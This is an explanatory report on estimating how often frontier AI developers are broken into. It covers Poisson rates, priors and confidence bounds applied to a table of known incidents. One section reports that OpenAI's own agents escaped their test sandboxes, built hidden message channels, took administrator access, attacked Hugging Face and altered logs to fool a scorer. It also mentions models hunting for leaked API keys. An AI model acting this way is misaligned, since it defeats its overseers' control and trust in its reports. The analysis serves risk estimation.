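# Estimating how often AI developers are broken into when few or no intrusions are known

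## What is being estimated, and why is it hard?

Only a handful of companies, known as frontier AI developers, train the most capable AI models. Each holds files that spies, criminals and competitors have reason to want. The most valuable are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. RAND, an American research organisation, called them a developer's "crown jewels" in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Security planners at these companies need to know how likely an intruder is to break in next year.

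How much a developer should spend on protection depends on how likely a theft is. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million. This figure is illustrative, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model in the hundreds of millions. Suppose also that a new security programme costs $20 million a year and would halve the chance of a theft. If that chance is 2% a year, the programme saves $5 million a year on average, which is less than it costs. At 10% it saves $25 million, slightly more than it costs, and at 50% it saves $125 million. These savings leave out the harm to everyone outside the company, which could well be larger than the developer's own loss.

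Published security guidance tends not to estimate that probability. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research know-how rather than weights, describes five levels of protection and the strength of attacker that each would stop. It leaves developers to judge whether the benefits of a given level justify its cost. The top two levels involve measures such as isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, and a company would want some idea of the odds of a break-in before agreeing to them.

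*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives two reasons to estimate risk as a number instead of calling it "low" or "significant". A developer or regulator can compare a number with a risk threshold, and a number is much easier to prove wrong than vague wording. The second reason is weaker for rare events. If the true chance of theft is 2% a year, a single developer would go 50 years between thefts on average, so its record would take a very long time to show that a forecast was wrong.

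### How vulnerable is a different question from how often

Most of the recent evidence concerns how strong the defences are. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it aims to protect its weights against most attackers without state backing. That aim does not cover sophisticated insiders, or nation-state attackers who can chain together previously unknown software flaws. Its next risk report added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of protecting against these groups, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

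Outside assessments support this. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times story that puts both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale for the security of model weights. Level 3 should keep out criminals but not a capable government. Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying RAND made them without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story.

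Even if all of this is right, it is not enough to estimate the rate of successful intrusions, which is the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the share that succeed. A security level bears on the success rate of one kind of attacker but does not indicate how often that attacker tries. A developer that faces two attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, should expect 0.1 intrusions a year. A developer with a far weaker defence, where each attempt has a 50% chance of success, should expect only 0.02 a year if it faces one attempt every 25 years.

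### Rates, exposure and the Poisson model

A countable event is an occurrence that meets a written definition of compromise and counts exactly once. Deciding what that definition should include is itself hard. Exposure is the total time developers are observed, measured in developer-years (one developer observed for one year). The rate, λ, is the expected number of countable events per developer-year. Two events in 40 developer-years would give an estimated rate of 0.05.

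The Poisson model turns a rate into probabilities. If the rate is λ and the exposure is T developer-years, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = exp(−λT)(λT)^k / k!

where k! means k × (k−1) × … × 1, and 0! equals 1. Take six developers for one year at a rate of 0.1 each, so that λT = 0.6. The formula gives a 54.9% chance of no event, 32.9% for exactly one, 9.9% for two and 2.3% for three or more.

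The exponential comes from dividing a year into n equal slices, each with a chance λ/n of an event. The chance of a year with no events is then (1 − λ/n)^n. With λ = 0.7, twelve monthly slices give 48.6% and 365 daily slices give 49.6%. As the slices shrink, the result approaches exp(−0.7), which is 49.7%. This calculation relies on both of the model's assumptions. It assumes a constant rate, because every slice has the same chance, and independence, because multiplying the chances is valid only if an event in one slice makes an event in another neither more nor less likely.

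The annual probability is the chance of at least one event in a year, or one minus the chance of none. For one developer with an annual rate of λ, it is 1 − exp(−λ), and for six developers with the same rate, it is 1 − exp(−6λ).

| Rate λ | Average gap between events at one developer | Annual probability for one developer | Annual probability that at least one of six has an event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
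| 0.02 | 50 years | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 9.5% | 45.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 years | 50.3% | 98.5% |

At low rates, the annual rate of break-ins and the probability of at least one in a year are nearly the same number. At a rate of 0.7 they differ noticeably, because the rate also includes second and third break-ins in the same year, and so can exceed 1.

The last two columns are easy to confuse. A forecaster who gives a 45% chance that at least one of six developers is compromised may fully agree with another who gives a bit under 10% for one particular developer. A security planner at one company needs the estimate for that company, while a government worried about any frontier model being stolen needs the estimate for the whole group.

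Both assumptions are questionable here. The rate of intrusions may not be constant. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers, which ought to increase the number of attackers who pose a serious threat. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers close off easier ways of extracting a model's abilities.

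The formula still works when the rate rises, provided λT is replaced with the sum of the rates in each developer-year. But a forecast that assumes a constant rate will be too low. If the rate doubles annually, from 0.02 in the first year to 0.16 in the fourth, the average is 0.075, and an analyst who assumes a constant rate would forecast a 7.2% chance of an intrusion in year five. If the doubling continues, the chance is actually 27.4%.

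Intrusions at different developers may not be independent, because attackers do go after several developers at once. US agencies say that six China-based firms ran large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which are made by four different companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Those campaigns did not steal weights but used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If intrusions followed the same pattern, the independence assumed in the table's last column would not hold. In the extreme case, where any intrusion that reaches one developer reaches all six, the 45.1% drops to 9.5%.

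### Working backwards from a count to a rate

The Poisson formula gives the probability of a count when the rate is known, but a planner knows the count and wants to estimate the rate. Bayesian statistics does this by starting with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates before the data come in. It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data at each possible rate, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior, the distribution over rates after the data.

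In a simplified example, ten firm-years of observation include one event, and only the three rates in the table are possible. The Poisson formula gives a likelihood of 0.164 for a rate of 0.02, 0.368 for 0.1, and 0.006 for 0.7. With equal prior weights, the posterior probabilities of the three rates are 30.4%, 68.4% and 1.2%. Averaging the three annual probabilities with those posterior weights gives a 7.7% chance of an event at one firm next year.

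A second analyst starts out more optimistic, with prior weights of 90%, 9% and 1%. After the same single event, this analyst puts 81.6% on the lowest rate, 18.3% on the middle one and almost nothing on the highest, and estimates an annual probability of 3.4%. Neither analyst has made a mistake, but one event is too little data to bring their estimates close together. With a record this short, any Bayesian estimate depends substantially on the prior.

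The other tradition, frequentist statistics, uses no priors and reports a confidence interval, whose two ends are called confidence bounds. If analysts repeatedly applied the procedure for a 95% confidence interval to fresh data, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying within any one interval. For one event in ten firm-years, the standard exact method gives an interval of 0.0025 to 0.56 events per firm-year. The upper bound means that if the true rate were 0.56, ten firm-years would produce one event or none only 2.5% of the time.

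A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the model and the prior. The Jeffreys prior is a common default, and for a Poisson rate λ it is proportional to 1/√λ. With this prior, the same data give a 95% credible interval of 0.011 to 0.47.

People often confuse credible intervals with confidence intervals. *First time seeing a rare event*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, gives the hypothetical example of someone who checks 100,000 dogs and finds one with two tails. The post uses a Jeffreys prior to put the chance of a two-tailed dog between about 1 and 47 in a million. It calls this range a confidence interval, but it is a credible interval. The exact confidence interval for the same dogs runs from about 0.3 to 56 in a million. The post's arithmetic is fine, but the label would mislead readers about what the 95% means.

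### Four defects in the data

Even a perfect record of intrusions at AI developers would be short, and the ones that exist are far from perfect.

Estimates based on few events are imprecise. In the ten-firm-year example, the top of the credible interval is 43 times the bottom. No choice of method can remove a spread that wide, because one event doesn't contain enough information to narrow it.

**Late discovery.** Some intrusions are discovered long after they begin and others never are, so a count of known events is too low, probably most of all for recent years. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at outside vendors used a stolen access key in April 2026 to reach Anthropic models, including one that was not generally available. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the restricted model had been accessible for roughly two weeks.

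**Clustering.** A campaign is one coordinated operation, or one shared weakness, that produces several victims. An analyst learns much less about the rate from six victims of one campaign than from six separate break-ins.

**Heavy-tailed losses.** In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare extreme values make up much or most of the total. If 99 incidents cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $1 billion, the hundredth accounts for 91% of the damage. A sample of twenty or thirty of these incidents will probably miss it.

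### The running example

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The report also notes other known breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The count of known incidents is therefore zero only if the definition is narrow, such as theft of model weights.

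The running example simplifies that record to six developers, each watched for four years, with no confirmed theft of weights by an outside intruder. This gives T = 24 developer-years and k = 0.

The figure of 24 developer-years is illustrative. It comes from counting six frontier developers over four years, but nobody has established that those numbers are exactly right. Four developers over three years would give 12 developer-years, and ten over five years would give 50. Giving all six the same intrusion rate is another simplification, because they differ in size, in the value of their models and in how well they guard them.

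Dividing zero known thefts by 24 developer-years gives a rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate for planning. The record is still informative, because standard methods can use it to limit how high the rate could plausibly be. Under the Poisson model, the expected number of thefts in 24 developer-years is about 0.5 at a rate of 0.02 per developer-year, 2.4 at a rate of 0.1, and nearly 17 at a rate of 0.7. These expected numbers include every theft that happens, while the record includes only thefts that somebody noticed, confirmed and made public.

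## What counts as a compromise of an AI developer, and how many are known?

The count in the running example is zero only because it covers just stolen model weights. If an analyst counts all unauthorized access to a developer's systems or models, there are at least eight known cases across six leading developers in four years. Two analysts who agree on every fact can therefore publish very different rates, and readers can't tell why unless each analyst defines what counts as a compromise.

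### Five definitions, from wide to narrow

These definitions are nested, so a case that meets one of them also meets every wider one.

1. Any unauthorised access: somebody enters a developer's systems or accounts, or uses its models, without permission. One employee's mailbox is enough.
2. Access to internal research: the intruder reaches material that research staff work with, such as private code, training machines or technical discussions.
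3. Theft of algorithmic secrets: the intruder takes know-how, such as a training method or the design of a model, or takes the weights.
4. Theft of model weights.
5. Theft of model weights by a state, or by a group working for one.

The third definition mentions weights only to keep the definitions nested, since a thief could copy the weights without learning how the developer trained the model.

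The widest definition yields the most data, but much of it concerns events a security planner could tolerate, and there is almost no data on the narrowly defined events that planners fear most. Thefts by states are especially hard to count because someone must also identify the thief. When a hacker got into OpenAI's internal staff forum in early 2023, the company concluded that the culprit was a private individual without government ties, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Outsiders cannot easily check that conclusion.

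The forum breach is also hard to place on the list. ITPro reports that the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies, but apparently no algorithms, training data or results. Digital Trends adds that the hacker did not reach the systems that hold the GPT code. Whether this was a theft of algorithmic secrets depends on whether design details count as such secrets or only the algorithms themselves do. It seems better to count design details, because staff discussions of how a product works are the kind of know-how a competitor would want.

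### Who and what to include

The five definitions specify what the intruder got, but not who the intruder was or whose systems were involved. In most of the known cases, whether to count the incident as a compromise depends on one of those two points.

Insiders have permission to read files but not to take them away. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software, beginning in May 2022. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer for allegedly taking confidential material. A lawsuit is only an allegation, so an analyst also has to decide how much proof a case needs before counting it.

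Suppliers also hold developers' data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers broke into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Much of it concerned job candidates, but Mercor also handles data from AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. Whether this was a compromise of Meta or another customer depends on what the files contained.

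Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at an Anthropic contractor used knowledge from the data leaked in the Mercor breach to get into Mythos, and then let colleagues use it. This is the same April 2026 incident that ai.rud.is describes. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The group could run Mythos but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they used. A developer can't do that once somebody has copied the weights, which is a good reason to distinguish unauthorised use from theft.

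Accidental leaks raise the opposite problem, because weights can get out without a break-in. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta lost control of the weights, but no intruder had entered its systems.

#### Researchers who break in to report flaws

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron got into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. The researchers began on 23 July, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), and by their own account could reach OpenAI's internal code by 25 July (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, *Hacking OpenAI*, 2026). They published on 13 September, so an analyst who dates cases by their headlines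 would put this one in the wrong month. That wouldn't change an annual count, but a December break-in that became public in January would be counted in the wrong year.

Bradbury (2026) reports in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that the three researchers avoided looking at sensitive information and showed they had access by proposing a harmless change to the code. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500. Because OpenAI pays outsiders to report flaws, it is debatable whether the entry was unauthorised.

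The case is some evidence about what share of serious attempts would succeed, but not about how often hostile intruders try, and the rate of compromise depends on both. Counting such cases would also make the estimated rate rise whenever a developer offered bigger rewards for finding flaws.

#### A developer's own AI agents

Some cases involve no human intruder. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that the company was training and testing escaped their isolated environments. In May 2026 the agents found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, and by late June they had administrator rights over an internal service that stores software. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that the agents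 rebuilt their message board two days after the fix, using a completely different method.

They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. By 19 July they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert that day started the investigation, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face for about a week.

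This episode includes two compromises, one of Hugging Face and one of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face does not train frontier models, so the attack on it does not count as a compromise of a frontier AI developer. Claude's break-ins at three outside organisations during tests, described in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026), do not count either. The takeover of OpenAI's systems meets the second definition if agents count as intruders.

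The OpenAI incident could count as one compromise or two. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem in early July, but the agents got back in by another route, so there are arguably two events. Counting one seems more sensible, because the same internal research model was behind both phases and used essentially the same method of coordinating through a shared service.

A stronger reason to count agent incidents separately is that their number depends on how many agents a developer runs and how well it confines them, while the number of thefts depends on how much spies and criminals want the weights. A combined rate would be a poor forecast of either. Agent incidents can also far outnumber thefts in a combined count. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) covers six reports that OpenAI released in September 2026 about misbehaving models.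 Some of the reports involved models uploading data publicly.

### The known cases

Because the definitions are nested, the table needs to give only the narrowest one that each case meets.

| Began | Case | Who was responsible | Narrowest definition met | Became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2022 | Copying of confidential AI files at Google | Insider, convicted | Algorithmic secrets | March 2024 |
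| Early 2023 | Entry into OpenAI's internal forum | Outside hacker | Algorithmic secrets (arguable) | July 2024 |
| March 2023 | Posting of Meta's LLaMA weights online | Somebody with access to an approved copy | Model weights (arguable) | March 2023 |
| November 2023 | Infiltration of Microsoft's email systems | Russian state hackers | Any access | January 2024 |
| 2025 | Removal of confidential material from xAI | Insider, alleged | Algorithmic secrets (alleged) | August 2025 |
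| Early 2026 | Breach of the supplier Mercor | Outside hackers | Any access (arguable) | Early 2026 |
| April 2026 | Use of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model | Contractor's worker and colleagues | Any access | April 2026 |
| May 2026 | Takeover of parts of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's own agents | Internal research | July 2026 |
| July 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's own agents | None, as the victim is not a frontier AI developer | July 2026 |
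| July 2026 | Entry into OpenAI's internal code | Outside researchers | Internal research | September 2026 |

The table gives a minimum count. Developers have no general duty to publish such incidents, and smaller cases are easy to miss even when somebody has reported them. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it more than a year later.

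No case meets the fifth definition. A state carried out the Microsoft infiltration, but there is no sign that the hackers took any weights.

### What the definition does to the rate

These cases can be turned into rates by looking at six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) over the four years from 2023 through 2026. That gives 24 developer-years, or slightly fewer because xAI did not exist until March 2023. Each case is counted in the year it began, so the Google case falls outside the period. Excluding the attack on Hugging Face as well leaves eight cases.

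The "every case" columns below include all eight cases, including the arguable and alleged ones. The "hostile outsiders" columns include only the two cases in which outside attackers entered the developer's own systems, the OpenAI forum and the Microsoft emails.

| Definition | Every case | Rate per developer-year | Hostile outsiders | Rate per developer-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unauthorised access | 8 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.08 |
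| Access to internal research | 5 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Theft of algorithmic secrets | 3 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Theft of model weights | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft of model weights by a state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Poisson model, a rate of 0.33 means a 28% chance of at least one event at a given developer in a year, and 0.08 means an 8% chance. Either percentage could be published as "the annual probability that an AI developer is compromised". If each of the six reports that Kovacs describes counted as another event, the highest count would rise from 8 to 14 and the rate from 0.33 to 0.58.

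The single case in the fourth row is the LLaMA leak. Anyone who says that nobody has ever stolen a frontier developer's weights is excluding this leak. That is a reasonable choice, since Meta gave out the copies itself and later made the weights of newer models free to download, but it changes the count from one to zero.

Random variation adds more uncertainty than the differences in definition. For two events in 24 developer-years, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.30 per developer-year, a factor of about 30, whereas 0.08 and 0.33 differ only by a factor of four. Still, an analyst can clear up the confusion over definitions without collecting more data, while narrowing the interval would take years of it.

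### Which firms, and from which year

The rate also depends on how many developers are counted, and there is no agreed list of frontier AI developers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* mentions that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates nine leading AI companies in its safety index. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for the most advanced models assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Over four years, that range gives 20 to 60 developer-years, so the same eight cases would give a rate between 0.13 and 0.40 per developer-year.

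A company belongs in the denominator only if a compromise there would probably have been counted in the numerator. KQED reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment, and noted that the others' silence does not mean they had no such incidents. If the other four companies would not have disclosed an incident, the exposure for agent incidents is 8 developer-years instead of 24. The one takeover in the table then gives a rate of 0.13 per developer-year, three times the 0.04 that an analyst gets by assuming that the other four had no incidents.

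Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, as are the AI groups at Meta and Microsoft. Counting the whole company makes for a bigger target than Anthropic, with many more mailboxes and staff, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier models. If an intrusion at Microsoft counts only when the intruder reaches its AI research, the number of hostile outsiders in the first row drops from two to one and the rate halves to 0.04.

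The boundary between a laboratory and its parent company matters much less for thefts of weights, because a thief who copies a model from anywhere in the company has still stolen it. The best rule is probably to treat the laboratory as the unit and include any company system that holds its weights or research.

The estimate can depend heavily on the starting year. Both attacks by hostile outsiders began in 2023, so an analyst who starts in January 2024 has 18 developer-years and no such attacks among the listed cases, while one who starts a year earlier has two. Either start date is reasonable, but it would be wrong to choose one after seeing when the cases occurred. It is safer to set a rule first, such as counting each company from the year it first trains a model above some amount of computing power. Possible thresholds include the 10^26 operations in California's law and the 10^25 above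 which the EU presumes that a model is among the riskiest. The higher threshold would start the count later and leave out much of 2023.

### What laws and forecasting questions count

One way to define a compromise is to borrow a legal definition, since lawyers have already argued over the wording. The two most relevant sets of rules are California's frontier AI law (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it do so as a way to comply with a binding duty under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), that article requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents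 to the EU's AI Office.

| | Relevant trigger | Who receives the report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach in which the developer's model was involved, including theft of its weights | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement |
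| Typical forecasting question | Credible public evidence that the named event happened before a set date | Nobody | None |

The California trigger is very narrow for counting thefts. If a foreign government copied a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report it under this clause unless someone was hurt. The law also covers harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

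None of the cases in the table clearly qualifies. KQED reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, partly because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear, because the exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and applies to evaluations designed to bring out deception against the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. Forlini reports that the agents altered records of their own actions to fool an automated scorer. A lawyer could therefore argue that the deception clause applies, though it also requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

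The EU wording is much closer to what an analyst needs. Under it, weights are exfiltrated when an unauthorised actor or the model itself accesses or transfers them from secure storage, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also treats AI models and accidental leaks as forms of insider threat. The takeover of OpenAI's research systems and the attack on Hugging Face look like cybersecurity breaches under this wording, but the 2023 forum breach does not, because no model was involved.

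Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI. Because the Code ties the reporting duty to the model, a literal reading could require Anthropic to report that entry, if it counted as a serious breach at all. A regulator who sorted reports by sender would then record a break-in at OpenAI under Anthropic.

Neither set of rules will produce a public list of incidents. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the EU treats the information it receives as confidential. From January 2027 California's emergency office must publish an annual summary, but it must anonymise and combine the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The summary could show no incidents even if several models had been stolen.

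Forecasting questions usually depend on what has become public, because somebody must be able to settle them by a deadline. A question written in early 2023 might have been whether credible media would report a hack of OpenAI's internal systems by the end of that year. The forum breach would not have made the answer "yes", because the press did not report it until July 2024. A forecaster who gave a low probability would have scored well despite being wrong about OpenAI's security. Many questions also cover "any" of several companies, so their answers are probabilities for the group.

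### The countable event

No legal text fits the running example, so it needs its own definition. A countable event is one operation in which an outside intruder copies, without permission, the weights of a frontier model that the developer has not made available for download. The intruder may copy them from the developer's systems or a supplier's. The event counts toward the year the intruder first got in, and it counts once for each developer that loses weights, however many models the intruder takes.

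The LLaMA leak doesn't count as a compromise here, because Meta gave the weights to the people it had approved. Neither does the Mythos case, in which the users ran a model without copying it. Entry into a system by researchers who have the developer's permission, or by the developer's own agents, is also excluded.

Leaving out insiders is the most debatable choice, since a stolen model does as much damage when an employee takes it. But insider theft depends on things like hiring and vetting, and the evidence about it comes from different sources. Under the Poisson model, an analyst can estimate the two rates separately and add them. If outsiders steal weights at a rate of 0.02 per developer-year and insiders at 0.01, the total is 0.03.

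Discovery is deliberately absent from the definition. A theft counts from the moment it happens, whether or not anyone ever notices.

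## What does a record of no known thefts say about the rate?

In the running example, six developers go four years, or 24 developer-years, without a known theft of model weights. This record is evidence against a high rate of theft, because if the rate were high, at least one developer would probably have had its weights stolen by now.

### The rule of three

Under the Poisson model, the chance of no thefts in T developer-years is exp(−λT). Over 24 developer-years, that chance is 62% at a rate λ of 0.02, 9% at 0.1 and about one in 20 million at 0.7. The clean record therefore almost rules out a rate of 0.7 and is some evidence against 0.1, but it is very weak evidence for or against 0.02.

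The rule of three condenses this into one number, the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

exp(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

λ = 3.00/T

With T = 24 developer-years, the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from zero to 0.125 thefts per developer-year. At that upper bound, the annual probability of a theft is 11.7% for one developer and 52.7% for at least one of six. The figure for one developer rises to 22.1% if the true exposure is 12 developer-years and falls to 5.8% if it is 50. Six developers would need 25 years without a theft to bring the upper bound down to 0.02 per developer-year.

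The rule comes from medicine, where researchers count patients instead of years. If none of n patients had a complication, and each had the same chance p of one, the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and p is close to 3/n. The usual source is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), although Winkler, Smith and Fryback also cite a 1981 article by Louis in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

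Some analysts will get a higher bound from the same record because they use the standard two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no events, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 3.69/T, or 0.154 in the running example. Breitung and Maes (2015) point out in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* that leaving the lower 2.5% unused makes the interval longer than a 95% interval needs to be.

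Both versions rely on the Poisson assumptions, so campaigns that hit several developers at once would weaken the bound. Both versions also limit only the rate of thefts that would have become known by now.

### Why the bound is not a best estimate

Winkler and colleagues retell Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its risk, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. But if the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients. The bound is high because the trial was small, and it is no reason to think the new agent is worse.

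The same confusion could be expensive for a developer. The $20 million security programme that halves the chance of a $500 million theft would save an average of $29 million a year if the annual probability of theft were 11.7%, but $5 million if it were 2%. A planner who used the 11.7% upper bound as an estimate would buy the programme, and a shorter record would raise the bound and make the programme look even more worthwhile. A lack of data about thefts doesn't justify buying the programme, though there may be good reasons to buy it.

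Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, also object to using the bound as an estimate. For n trials without an event, they propose 1/(2.5n), which is about 0.017 in the running example and roughly a seventh of the bound. They consider the probability that a second sample of the same size would contain no more events than the first, and choose the estimate of that probability with the smallest worst-case error. In large samples with no events, this amounts to solving exp(−λT) = 2/3.

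Explosives testers use another method, which sets the right-hand side to 1/2 and gives 0.029. The rule of three sets it to 0.05 and gives 0.125. An analyst cannot determine from the record which of these numbers to use.

Combining several upper bounds also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose an analyst splits thefts by outsiders into three routes, such as stolen passwords, software flaws and suppliers. None has produced a known theft, so each gets a bound of 0.125, and the three sum to 0.375. Without the split, the same record gives a bound of 0.125 for all routes together.

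#### After the first theft

If the 24 developer-years had contained one theft, the observed rate would be 1/24, or 0.042. The upper bound would now be the rate at which one theft or none has a 5% probability:

exp(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05

This gives λ = 4.74/T, or 0.198. The observed rate rises from zero to 0.042 while the bound rises by 58%, so the bound is much steadier in relative terms.

An analyst should not report 3/T while the count is zero and then switch to the observed rate after the first theft, because the estimate would fall from 0.125 to 0.042 when a theft happened. Quigley and Revie criticise this kind of switching in general. The mistake is easy to make because the observed rate looks like a sensible estimate as soon as it is above zero.

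If the analyst uses a one-sided bound from the Jeffreys prior both before and after the first event, the bound roughly doubles, from 1.92/T to 3.91/T. *First time seeing a rare event* says that the interval grows by about 50%, but the post compares the one-sided rule of three before the event with a two-sided interval from the Jeffreys prior after it.

### Adding a prior

To get a best estimate rather than a bound, an analyst needs a prior. For Poisson counts the most convenient is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to

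λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. The shape parameter a controls how much probability lies near zero. If a is below 1, the density climbs without limit as the rate approaches zero.

The likelihood of x events in T developer-years is proportional to λ^x exp(−λT). Multiplying it by the prior adds the exponents:

λ^(a+x−1) exp(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, so the update from prior to posterior is

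Gamma(a, b) → Gamma(a + x, b + T)

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of a events in b developer-years, added to the real one. The posterior mean, (a + x)/(b + T), is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with weight b/(b + T) on the prior mean.

A planner wants the chance of a theft next year, which has to allow for uncertainty about the rate. Averaging exp(−λ), the chance of a year with no theft, over the posterior gives ((b+T)/(b+T+1))^(a+x). The annual probability is one minus that:

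1 − ((b+T)/(b+T+1))^(a+x)

For example, a prior equivalent to one theft in 26 developer-years, updated on 24 developer-years without a theft, gives a posterior of Gamma(1, 50). A developer's probability of at least one theft in the next year is then 1 − 50/51, or 2.0%. The probability of at least one theft that year among six developers with the same unknown rate is 1 − 50/56, or 10.7%.

### Default priors disagree when the count is zero

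Statisticians have proposed several priors, usually called noninformative, that are meant to add as little information as possible. Three of them set b to zero and differ only in a. The uniform prior (a = 1) gives every rate the same density, and the Jeffreys prior has a = 1/2. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes a = 1/3.

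| Prior | a | Posterior mean rate | 95% upper bound on the rate | Annual probability for one developer | Annual probability for at least one of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.021 | 0.080 | 2.0% | 10.6% |
| Kerman's neutral prior | 1/3 | 0.014 | 0.061 | 1.4% | 7.2% |

With no events and b = 0, the posterior mean is a/T. T comes from the record, but the analyst chooses a, and doubling a doubles the estimate. Kerman points out that the data contain no evidence that the rate is above zero, so all such evidence must come from the prior. As a approaches zero, the whole posterior concentrates at a rate of zero.

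This can mislead someone who picks a prior because it looks harmless. Analysts sometimes use Gamma(0.001, 0.001) as a vague default, but in the running example it gives an annual probability of 0.004%, which is far too confident a conclusion to draw from 24 developer-years.

The disagreement shrinks quickly once the record includes thefts. The uniform estimate is three times the neutral one with no thefts, 1.5 times with one, and 1.125 times with five. Atwood and Vaurio (2014) likewise note in *Zero failure data* that even a few failures make the details of the prior matter much less.

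#### Which default is best?

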